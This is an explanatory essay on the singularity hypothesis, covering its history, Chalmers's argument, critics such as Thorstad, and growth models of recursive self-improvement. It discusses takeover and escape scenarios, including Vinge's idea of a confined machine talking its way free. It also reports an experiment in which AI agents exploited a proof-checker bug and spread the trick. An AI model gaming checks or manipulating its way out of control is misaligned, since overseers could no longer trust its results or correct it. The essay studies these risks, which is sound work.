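# The technological singularity hypothesis, and whether superhuman AI would end the risks of human self-direction

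## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) far surpasses human intellect and humans no longer control the course of society. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that this will happen. Many who hold it expect the change to be sudden, because a machine better than people at designing machines could design its own successor, which could design another. Some of them also argue that if machines steered society, people would escape the dangers of governing themselves, such as war, bad policy and failures to cooperate.

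The idea of a technological singularity dates to the 1950s. For decades it came up mostly in mathematicians' passing remarks and in science fiction, but now the heads of AI companies describe it as already happening. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes that line alongside a similar one from Elon Musk and asks whether AI has crossed any such threshold. The answer depends largely on the meaning of "singularity", which the people who shaped the idea defined differently.

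### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing and died in February 1957. His friend Stanisław Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote the obituary, and the American Mathematical Society printed it in 1958. In the draft, Ulam (1957) recalls in a single sentence a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. He does not mention thinking machines in that sentence, and he does not explain the term. In mathematics, a singularity is a point near which a quantity can outgrow every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero.

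Most histories of the singularity begin with von Neumann, who discussed accelerating technology in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine. Von Neumann (1955) observed that people had mostly used faster machines to operate over larger areas rather than to do the same things in less time, since human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. While there was still room to expand, the expansion absorbed the tensions that technology caused. By the 1950s the room was running out. Nuclear weapons could reach anywhere, and he expected deliberate control of the climate within decades. He saw no cure for this. He wrote that any search for "automatically safe channels" for progress would end in frustration, and that the only safety, a relative one, lay in people's "intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgment".

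The British statistician Irving John Good (1959) supplied the mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM. He predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. People would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and the result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines dealt with those problems. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Researchers now call this the problem of alignment, which means matching what an AI system pursues to what the people it serves intend or value.

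Six years later, in a widely quoted passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building one early.

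Good's machine is now called a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. The process he described is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps to build still better AI. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough for each round of progress to speed up the next without outside help. Good did not distinguish the two, but recursive self-improvement could also proceed slowly or gradually stop.

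Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, applied the term "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first published attempt at the subject. He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

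Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He had read Ulam's sentence and thought von Neumann meant normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

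He also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. He called a mind weakly superhuman if it was like a human one but ran much faster, and admitted that he could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be beyond that. To show the difference, he imagined greatly speeding up a dog's mind and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would ever produce a human insight.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. As evidence, he lists milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. He estimates that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring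 about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book predicts that a machine will be able to pass as human in conversation in 2029 and that the singularity will come in about 2045, a date based largely on trends in the price of computing.

The milestones are weaker evidence than they look. Anyone who lists important events today will remember more of the recent ones, and that alone would make the gaps between events shrink. Kurzweil replies that fifteen lists by different compilers show the same pattern. But all fifteen compilers looked back from roughly the same moment, so their agreement does not rule out this bias.

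### Acceleration, horizon, explosion

By 2005, "singularity" covered separate claims about the pace of technology in general, the limits of prediction, and machines that improve themselves. As far as Ulam's sentence shows, von Neumann held only that technology was accelerating towards some break in human affairs. Good argued that self-improving machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. His argument did not depend on a long historical trend, and would work just as well in a century of slow progress if someone built such a machine. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers follows Good and uses the word for the intelligence explosion.

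Kurzweil's version also predicts accelerating change, and it gives a date for the singularity. He expects machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, but he sees this as the latest part of an accelerating trend that began with the first cells. He does not expect a discontinuity (a jump in capability far above the earlier trend). In his view, growth stays finite, and only people with unassisted brains would experience it as a sudden break.

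Vinge also believed in the intelligence explosion, but he chose the name "singularity" for the limit it puts on prediction. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he explained that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Taken strictly, this conflicts with Kurzweil, who forecasts the power of machine intelligence to the end of the century. Kurzweil's answer is that people have enough power of abstraction to say something meaningful about life after the singularity, though he found it difficult. A post in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* argues similarly that people may be like ants to such minds and still draw some simple conclusions about how those minds will behave. Vinge did not hold strictly to his own claim either, since he expected the new minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech and to copy and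 merge parts of themselves.

The strict version would also be a problem for optimists. If nothing beyond the horizon is knowable, the prediction that superhuman AI will end war has no more basis than a forecast of extinction. Anyone who wants to argue that the singularity would make people safer therefore has to reject the strict version.

### What it means to steer a society

Much of the hypothesis concerns who is in charge. Human self-direction means that people set the goals of their own societies, choose the means and correct their mistakes. Steering a society or an organisation consists of five tasks, called control functions: setting goals, choosing means, carrying them out, checking results and overriding decisions.

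The Bank of England is a useful example because British law divides these functions among several bodies. The Treasury sets the goal of 2 per cent annual inflation. A nine-member committee chooses the means by voting on the interest rate. The Bank's staff carry out the decision, chiefly by paying that rate on commercial banks' deposits with the Bank. The Office for National Statistics measures inflation, and if the figure is more than one percentage point from the target, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the Chancellor, who heads the Treasury. The Treasury can temporarily override the committee in extreme economic circumstances, and Parliament can change the whole arrangement.

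A machine could take over any one of these jobs without the others, so "AI takes control" is unclear unless the speaker specifies which jobs. If the Bank let a program set the interest rate, the program would choose the means, but the Treasury would still set the 2 per cent target and could still have the program switched off. The transfer of power would be very different if the program could also change the target and nobody could reverse it.

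### Four claims that can come apart

With these terms in place, the full hypothesis, including the hope of greater safety, breaks down into four claims:

1. AI comes to outdo human intellect in nearly all intellectual work.
2. It does so through an intelligence explosion.
3. The control functions pass from people to AI.
4. The dangers of human self-direction then come to an end.

The later steps do not follow just because AI becomes clever enough, though people often present them all as one story. Suppose that engineers spend thirty years building a system that is better than any person at economics and nearly everything else. Progress is steady and expensive, and each version takes about as long to build as the one before. The Bank of England's committee reads the system's forecast before every meeting and then votes as it always has. One year the system predicts that a rate rise will cause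 a recession, the committee raises the rate anyway, and the recession arrives. In this example AI has surpassed human intellect, but there has been no intelligence explosion, people have kept every control function, and they are still harmed by their own mistakes.

Klainerman applies a similar distinction between ability and explosion to real events. His essay came out in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI had announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on the solution. He expects machines to beat people at more and more of the tasks traditionally used to measure intelligence. But he denies that such feats show a self-sustaining process of improvement, and he expects the major new ideas in AI design to keep coming from humans for the foreseeable future. That forecast is open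 to dispute, but the distinction behind it seems right. Solving a problem is evidence of skill at solving problems, and a different kind of measurement is needed to find out whether that skill shortens the next round of AI development.

Humans could also hand over control without superintelligence. Parliament, for example, could already adopt a simple, binding formula for setting interest rates.

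The founders of the idea disagreed about control, and none of them quite promised safety. Vinge was sure that people would lose control. He wrote that a superhuman machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He thought confinement would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He also doubted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would build the more dangerous kind. He thought a legal ban would only ensure that someone else built one first. He counted human extinction among the possible results. He thought the most one could ask for was that humans would become their own successors, and that those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly.

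Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and so "gain power over our fates", rather than hand control to outsiders. He warned that the singularity would also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations. In the same chapter, he quotes Good's famous passage but stops just before the condition that the machine be docile.

Good came closest to the claim about safety. He tied human survival to the ultraintelligent machine, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) he proposed a plan for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries. This falls short of the full claim, since countries that cooperate by computer may still govern themselves, and in the same article he suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers of the machines.

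The fourth claim would be true by definition if people no longer directed their own affairs, because no disaster could then result from their doing so. But people care whether they would be less likely to die in a war or lose their livelihoods, whoever or whatever was to blame. Good noticed this difficulty early on. Suitably motivated machines could offer useful political and economic advice, Good (1962) wrote, and they would need to do so to make up for the problems their own existence had created.

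## The argument from self-improvement to superintelligence

Good needed only a few sentences to get from a clever machine to an intelligence explosion. In 2010, Chalmers spelled the argument out in premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it fails:

1. There will be human-level AI, meaning AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
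3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, which Chalmers places as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

The conclusion is that there will be superintelligence. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so this version doesn't require anything to happen suddenly. He also qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything, such as a war or a ban, that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

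### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI is that if the brain is a machine, and people learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will behave intelligently. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the evolutionary argument. Intelligence might be an accident that happens on very few planets, and anyone who asks how easily it evolves will be living on one of them. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers conceded enough of this to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

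Some philosophers, such as John Searle, object that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this dispute by judging intelligence only by behaviour. That seems right for this purpose, because a machine that outwits people will change the world whether or not it understands anything.

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, a forecast that now looks cautious. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues think it may arrive within a decade. They note that current models already outperform people in many respects but are not yet general enough.

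The step past human level depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not give parents more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, which supports the premise that human-level AI will come from an extendible method. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these increase "effective compute", the computing power available after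 allowing for better algorithms, roughly tenfold each year. It would be an odd coincidence if these increases stopped producing more intelligent systems exactly at human level.

The self-improvement loop comes in at the last step, where Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so can its successor. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. It is enough for the thesis to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

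If the gains halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines keep improving but never get more than about 21 per cent above human level.

Chalmers has little evidence that the real world is closer to the first case. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers, so the example does not link design ability to intelligence. It therefore fails as evidence for the thesis even if Turing's achievement was as disproportionate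 as Chalmers thinks. Chalmers admitted in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument. He thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on proportionality, and was disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is better than any existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including teaching teachers. A superteacher could therefore train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and a human brain can absorb only so much. AI designers can get around the brain's limits because they can redesign the learner as well as the training, but they have no guarantee that each gain will carry over in full to the next generation.

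The proportionality thesis also leaves the timing open. If each generation took twenty years, 49 of them would take nearly a thousand years. Chalmers justifies "soon" by adding that the machines will run on much faster hardware than brains, which would shorten each generation. An intelligence explosion, in which each generation speeds up the next, therefore requires more than the proportionality thesis.

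### What could prevent it

Some of the obstacles Chalmers considers are structural. People may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the returns may diminish, as in the example above. He also worries that different abilities may not be correlated, so a machine might keep getting better at programming without getting better at science or at making peace.

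The defeaters are obstacles that leave the ability intact but stop anyone from using it. A world war could destroy the necessary industry, or energy and money could run short. People could ban the research or lose interest in it. The machines could also decline to build successors, because people designed them that way or because they conclude that successors would not serve their interests. A machine that cannot be sure its successor will share its aims has the same alignment problem that people have with the machine.

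Chalmers thinks that if anything stops the process, it will most likely be a lack of will or a deliberate ban. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, their consensus was that the United States would not ban such AI, because a ban would only make it more likely that a foreign power would develop it first.

Because of the condition about defeaters, someone could accept all three premises and still think superintelligence is unlikely, for instance if they expected an international ban to hold.

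### How fast, and whether one project could pull ahead

Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, tried to say more about speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad sets it out, his formula is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and each doubling takes as long as the last.

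Bostrom also considers the case in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Each doubling of intelligence then takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into two years. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model is called singular. In Bostrom's own example, intelligence reaches infinity in 18 months. Physics rules out a literal infinity, but Bostrom thought it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence would take between minutes and a few years.

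The weak point in the argument is its assumption that recalcitrance falls. Bostrom supported this assumption with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If computers doubled in ability every 18 months under constant effort, each unit of improvement must have taken less effort than the last. But the effort grew. Thorstad cites an economic study which found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Doubling the transistors on a chip also doesn't double its intelligence. I think these objections are decisive against Bostrom's use of the trend, though recalcitrance could still fall for some other reason.

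Bostrom also suggests that an AI might absorb the entire Library of Congress, or that a single software insight might complete the design. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it, and that such an insight is possible but nobody has given evidence for it.

The speed of self-improvement affects who ends up in charge. If it leads to superintelligence within days, the leading project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. The result could be a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If the process takes decades, rivals and governments have time to respond.

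The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated self-improving AI in 2008, in a long exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one project could build an AI that improved itself until it overpowered the rest of the world, before others could catch up. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain gave one species control of the planet. Hanson thought progress comes from many small improvements, spread across many organisations that buy from and copy each other. Farming and industry had each sped up economic growth enormously without letting one small team take over the world. He expected AI to speed up growth again, but with the gains spread widely.

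Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how quickly improvements leak to rivals compared with how quickly the leader makes new ones. So far the evidence favours Hanson. Genewein and colleagues cite two AI-generated arguments from 2026 against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. One came from OpenAI and the other from its rival Anthropic, as we would expect if neither had a large lead. But Yudkowsky's scenario begins only when AI can do most of the work of improving AI. A three-month lead would matter far more if AI could advance by several generations in that time.

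### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad disputes a stronger claim than the one Chalmers reaches. He takes the singularity hypothesis to mean that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He gives five reasons to doubt it.

He begins by arguing that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim, which requires extraordinary evidence. Steep growth in the past is poor evidence that growth will stay steep. For example, a famous 1960 model of world population, fitted to past growth, predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

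The best reply is that the burden of proof depends on the claim. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish people who think AI's transformation of society is inevitable from those who think it merely likely, and place the heavy burden on the first group. Someone who predicts that progress will stop near human level also owes an explanation, since evolution is unlikely to have reached the upper limit of intelligence. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes an intermediate position, arguing that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof holds against forecasts of superintelligence within days, but is much weaker against Chalmers's "within centuries".

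Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the remaining fish are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem rather than in whoever works on it.

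That is probably true, but AI could also increase the number of researchers. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, whereas Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lab could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. Rising difficulty slows progress only if it outpaces the growth in research effort, so it could slow self-improvement but does not show that self-improvement will fade. Slow experiments could also hold back progress, since adding researchers does not make them finish sooner.

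Thorstad's third ground is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories, power stations and physical experiments are obvious candidates for the slow tenth. This rules out endless acceleration unless someone finds a way around every bottleneck. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI research into a year, so the argument does little to rule out a dangerous burst of progress.

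The fourth ground is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, their heat is hard to remove, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a ceiling, but sees little reason to think that the human brain is close to it. Better algorithms can also raise performance on the same chips. Physical limits therefore count against infinite growth, but they give little evidence about whether the ceiling is low enough to keep machines near human level.

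Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

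The weak point of this argument is the choice of scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains Elo at a steady rate therefore improves its odds exponentially. Other scales make progress look slower than it is. El Louadi (2025) reports in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top.

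Thorstad can fairly reply that those who believe in an intelligence explosion should then propose a better scale. His objection still defeats any attempt to infer growth in intelligence directly from growth in hardware. But it does not show that AI's ability to do AI research, a separate quantity, grows too slowly to sustain self-improvement.

The disagreement is partly about what the hypothesis is. *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), a reply to recent sceptics, describes it as a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. That could happen without any of the growth curves that Thorstad finds implausible.

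### Routes and obstacles as of 2026

Genewein and colleagues, in a report first published in June 2026 and since revised, describe a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It would also finish the work perhaps ten times faster. They do not assume that it has to be a single machine.

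They describe four routes from human-level AI to such a system and expect progress on several at once. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data. They could find a fundamentally new way to build AI, which is the hardest route to forecast. They could combine many human-level systems into something like a company or a market. Finally, AI could improve AI by writing better code, designing better chips, producing better training data, or dividing up work more efficiently and using the savings to expand. The program AlphaZero, an early example of improvement through data, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from games against itself.

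Combining many systems is the most important route for Chalmers's argument, because it does not depend on the proportionality thesis. Suppose no AI ever becomes more intelligent than a good human expert. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, a company could run ten billion copies for every one it can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. Chalmers similarly imagined a being that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years. It is still unclear how much copies would gain from working together. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and copies of one model may all make the same mistakes.

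The DeepMind researchers also list seven possible obstacles, each with something that might overcome it:

| Obstacle | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| High-quality training data runs out | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money, energy and chips cannot keep pace | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Today's neural networks cannot reach human-level generality | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
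| Research gets harder | Large numbers of artificial researchers |
| AI cannot form new concepts from raw data | Learning by interacting with the world, or large groups of AIs |
| Nobody can reliably test superhuman ability | Tests that AI helps to create and run |
| Governments or the public slow development down | Economic and military competition |

They do not claim to know which of these obstacles would stop progress and which would only slow it. The most speculative is the need for new concepts. They doubt that a current type of model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could work its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, AI would have to find new concepts through experiments, which take time however fast the AI thinks.

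A self-improvement loop needs a way to test whether a new version is better than the old one. If the test has a flaw, the loop may produce systems that are better at exploiting it, and the scores will keep rising. AI agents have already exploited a flawed test in an experiment where they had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

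### Whether intelligence is one measurable quantity

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call one system 10 per cent more intelligent than another. Thorstad grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but many critics do not. They hold that there are many ways to compare minds and that none of them deserves to be called "intelligence". Abilities that occur together in people may also occur separately in machines. Even if intelligence is a single quantity, whether the argument works depends on the scale used to measure it. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

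The most ambitious attempt at a universal measure of intelligence is the Legg–Hutter score, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the DeepMind report. It averages how well a system would do on every task that a computer could in principle specify, giving simpler tasks more weight. A task's weight halves with every extra bit in its shortest possible description, so a task that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The definition is exact, but no computer can calculate the score, and it covers endless tasks that nobody will ever care about. Genewein and colleagues use it only to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, and they acknowledge that real systems may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

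Chalmers gives a better answer by dropping the word "intelligence" from the argument. The self-improvement loop requires only some ability that helps a system create successors with more of it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate, and people can measure parts of it, for example by how much computing power a new algorithm saves. If that skill does help systems create more skilled successors, the loop can run even if general intelligence does not exist.

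A version of the objection still applies to the other abilities people care about, which improve only if they are linked to the one that drives the loop. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and suspects that wisdom may be less closely linked than calculation. He adds that skilled designers might be able to build wise systems without being wise themselves. But they would have to recognise wisdom when they had built it. An engineer can find out within days whether a new algorithm saves computing power, but it can take decades to learn whether a peace settlement was good.

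## When a feedback loop explodes and when it fades

A better training algorithm lets an AI company run more artificial researchers on the same chips, and those researchers may find the next improvement sooner. Whether such gains build into an intelligence explosion depends on how much each one adds to the next. Economists and AI researchers often study this with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the ability that drives the loop, such as how much research a company's AI can do on a given stock of chips, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the initial pace. The exponent r sets the strength of the feedback, because each doubling of A multiplies the speed by 2^r.

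When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A grows by the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. This is exponential growth. When r is below 1, A keeps rising but the percentage falls. When r is above 1, the percentage climbs as A climbs, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. In this table, A starts at 1 and at first grows at a continuously compounded rate of 50 per cent a year:

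| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 12 | 148 | – |

With r at 1.5, each fourfold increase takes half as long as the one before. A takes two years to reach 4, another year to reach 16 and six more months to reach 64, so infinitely many fourfold increases fit into four years. For any r above 1, the singularity comes 1/((r − 1)k) years after the start. In Bostrom's case of falling recalcitrance, r = 2.

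After one year the three columns are almost the same, so a company with rough measurements of its own progress could not tell which column described it.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a model of this kind can fit well for a long time and then break down before it reaches infinity. He cites the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that the growth rate of the human population had risen roughly in proportion to its size over the last million years. This pattern is again r = 2, and it described history better than an exponential would have until it ended in the twentieth century.

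### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The exponent r combines two effects that economists have studied in ordinary research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, which is the effect Thorstad relies on. Each doubling of A makes the next 10 per cent gain 2^β times as hard.

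If the number of researchers, L, stays fixed, A has the exponent 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth fades. Human societies have avoided this by training more researchers. As long as L grows at a steady rate, A can grow steadily too, λ/β times as fast as L.

Now suppose AI can do everything a human researcher can. A company with computing power C can run C × A artificial researchers, where A is the efficiency of its algorithms. Putting CA in place of L gives

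dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. With a fixed stock of chips, the loop explodes if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty. It fades if λ is smaller.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.3. When A doubles, the company has twice as many researchers, but some of their work overlaps, so they do only 1.74 times as much useful work. The next gain is 1.41 times as hard, so growth speeds up by a factor of 1.74/1.41, or about 1.23. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes under ten months, the third takes under eight, and the infinite series of doublings finishes in about 5.3 years.

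Swapping the two numbers gives an r of 0.7. Each doubling now brings 1.41 times the work but 1.74 times the difficulty, so the second doubling takes almost 15 months and the tenth takes six and a half years. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 30 years, compared with less than five in the exploding case. In a fading loop, improvement never stops, but the percentage growth falls.

The real value of λ/β seems to be close to the borderline. Since A grows λ/β times as fast as research effort when growth is steady, we can estimate the ratio from past growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take it to be about 1, because both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into improving them have roughly tripled each year. But the efficiency estimates they collect vary widely. One study estimates a 2.5-fold yearly gain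 in large models, and another, which counts every stage of training, estimates a tenfold gain. With effort tripling, those figures would put the ratio anywhere from about 0.8, where the loop fades, to 2.1, where it explodes.

Even a good estimate from the past might not hold for an enormous artificial workforce. The equation treats λ as a constant, which implies that a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. He notes that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test one improvement before they can start on the next. AI training also has steps that must happen in order, and a million artificial researchers would need a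 way to avoid repeating each other's work.

Trammell suggests treating the ability to divide up research as a separate technology. If it improves as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the rest of technology, the explosion comes later. If it improves more slowly still, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. He still thinks an explosion is probable, partly because AI systems can share code and results without years of training. Hardly anyone has measured how well AI systems' work divides up, so little evidence supports forecasts that extend today's λ to billions of researchers.

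The model could also understate the effect, because A is efficiency, so the company gets more researchers but never more intelligent ones. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something like a lower bound, since the company could also use the researchers to make better ones.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The equation with A^r has no middle ground between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord shows that the gap comes from the choice of formula. He starts with the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where the speed can depend on A in any way, and asks how long A takes to climb to infinity. At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all these times gives

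t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the total time is finite, A reaches infinity at that time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. f must also stay positive, or A would stop growing at a finite value. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the total time is 1. For f(A) = A, it is infinite, so exponential growth never becomes singular.

If f(A) = A log A, the growth rate rises with A, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it does not become infinite in finite time. If A starts at 2 and the constants are such that it squares every year, it reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first four years and passes 4 billion in the fifth.

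This could happen if each researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Kurzweil preferred this formula for that reason and because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Although he did the most to popularise the singularity, he did not believe that growth would become mathematically infinite.

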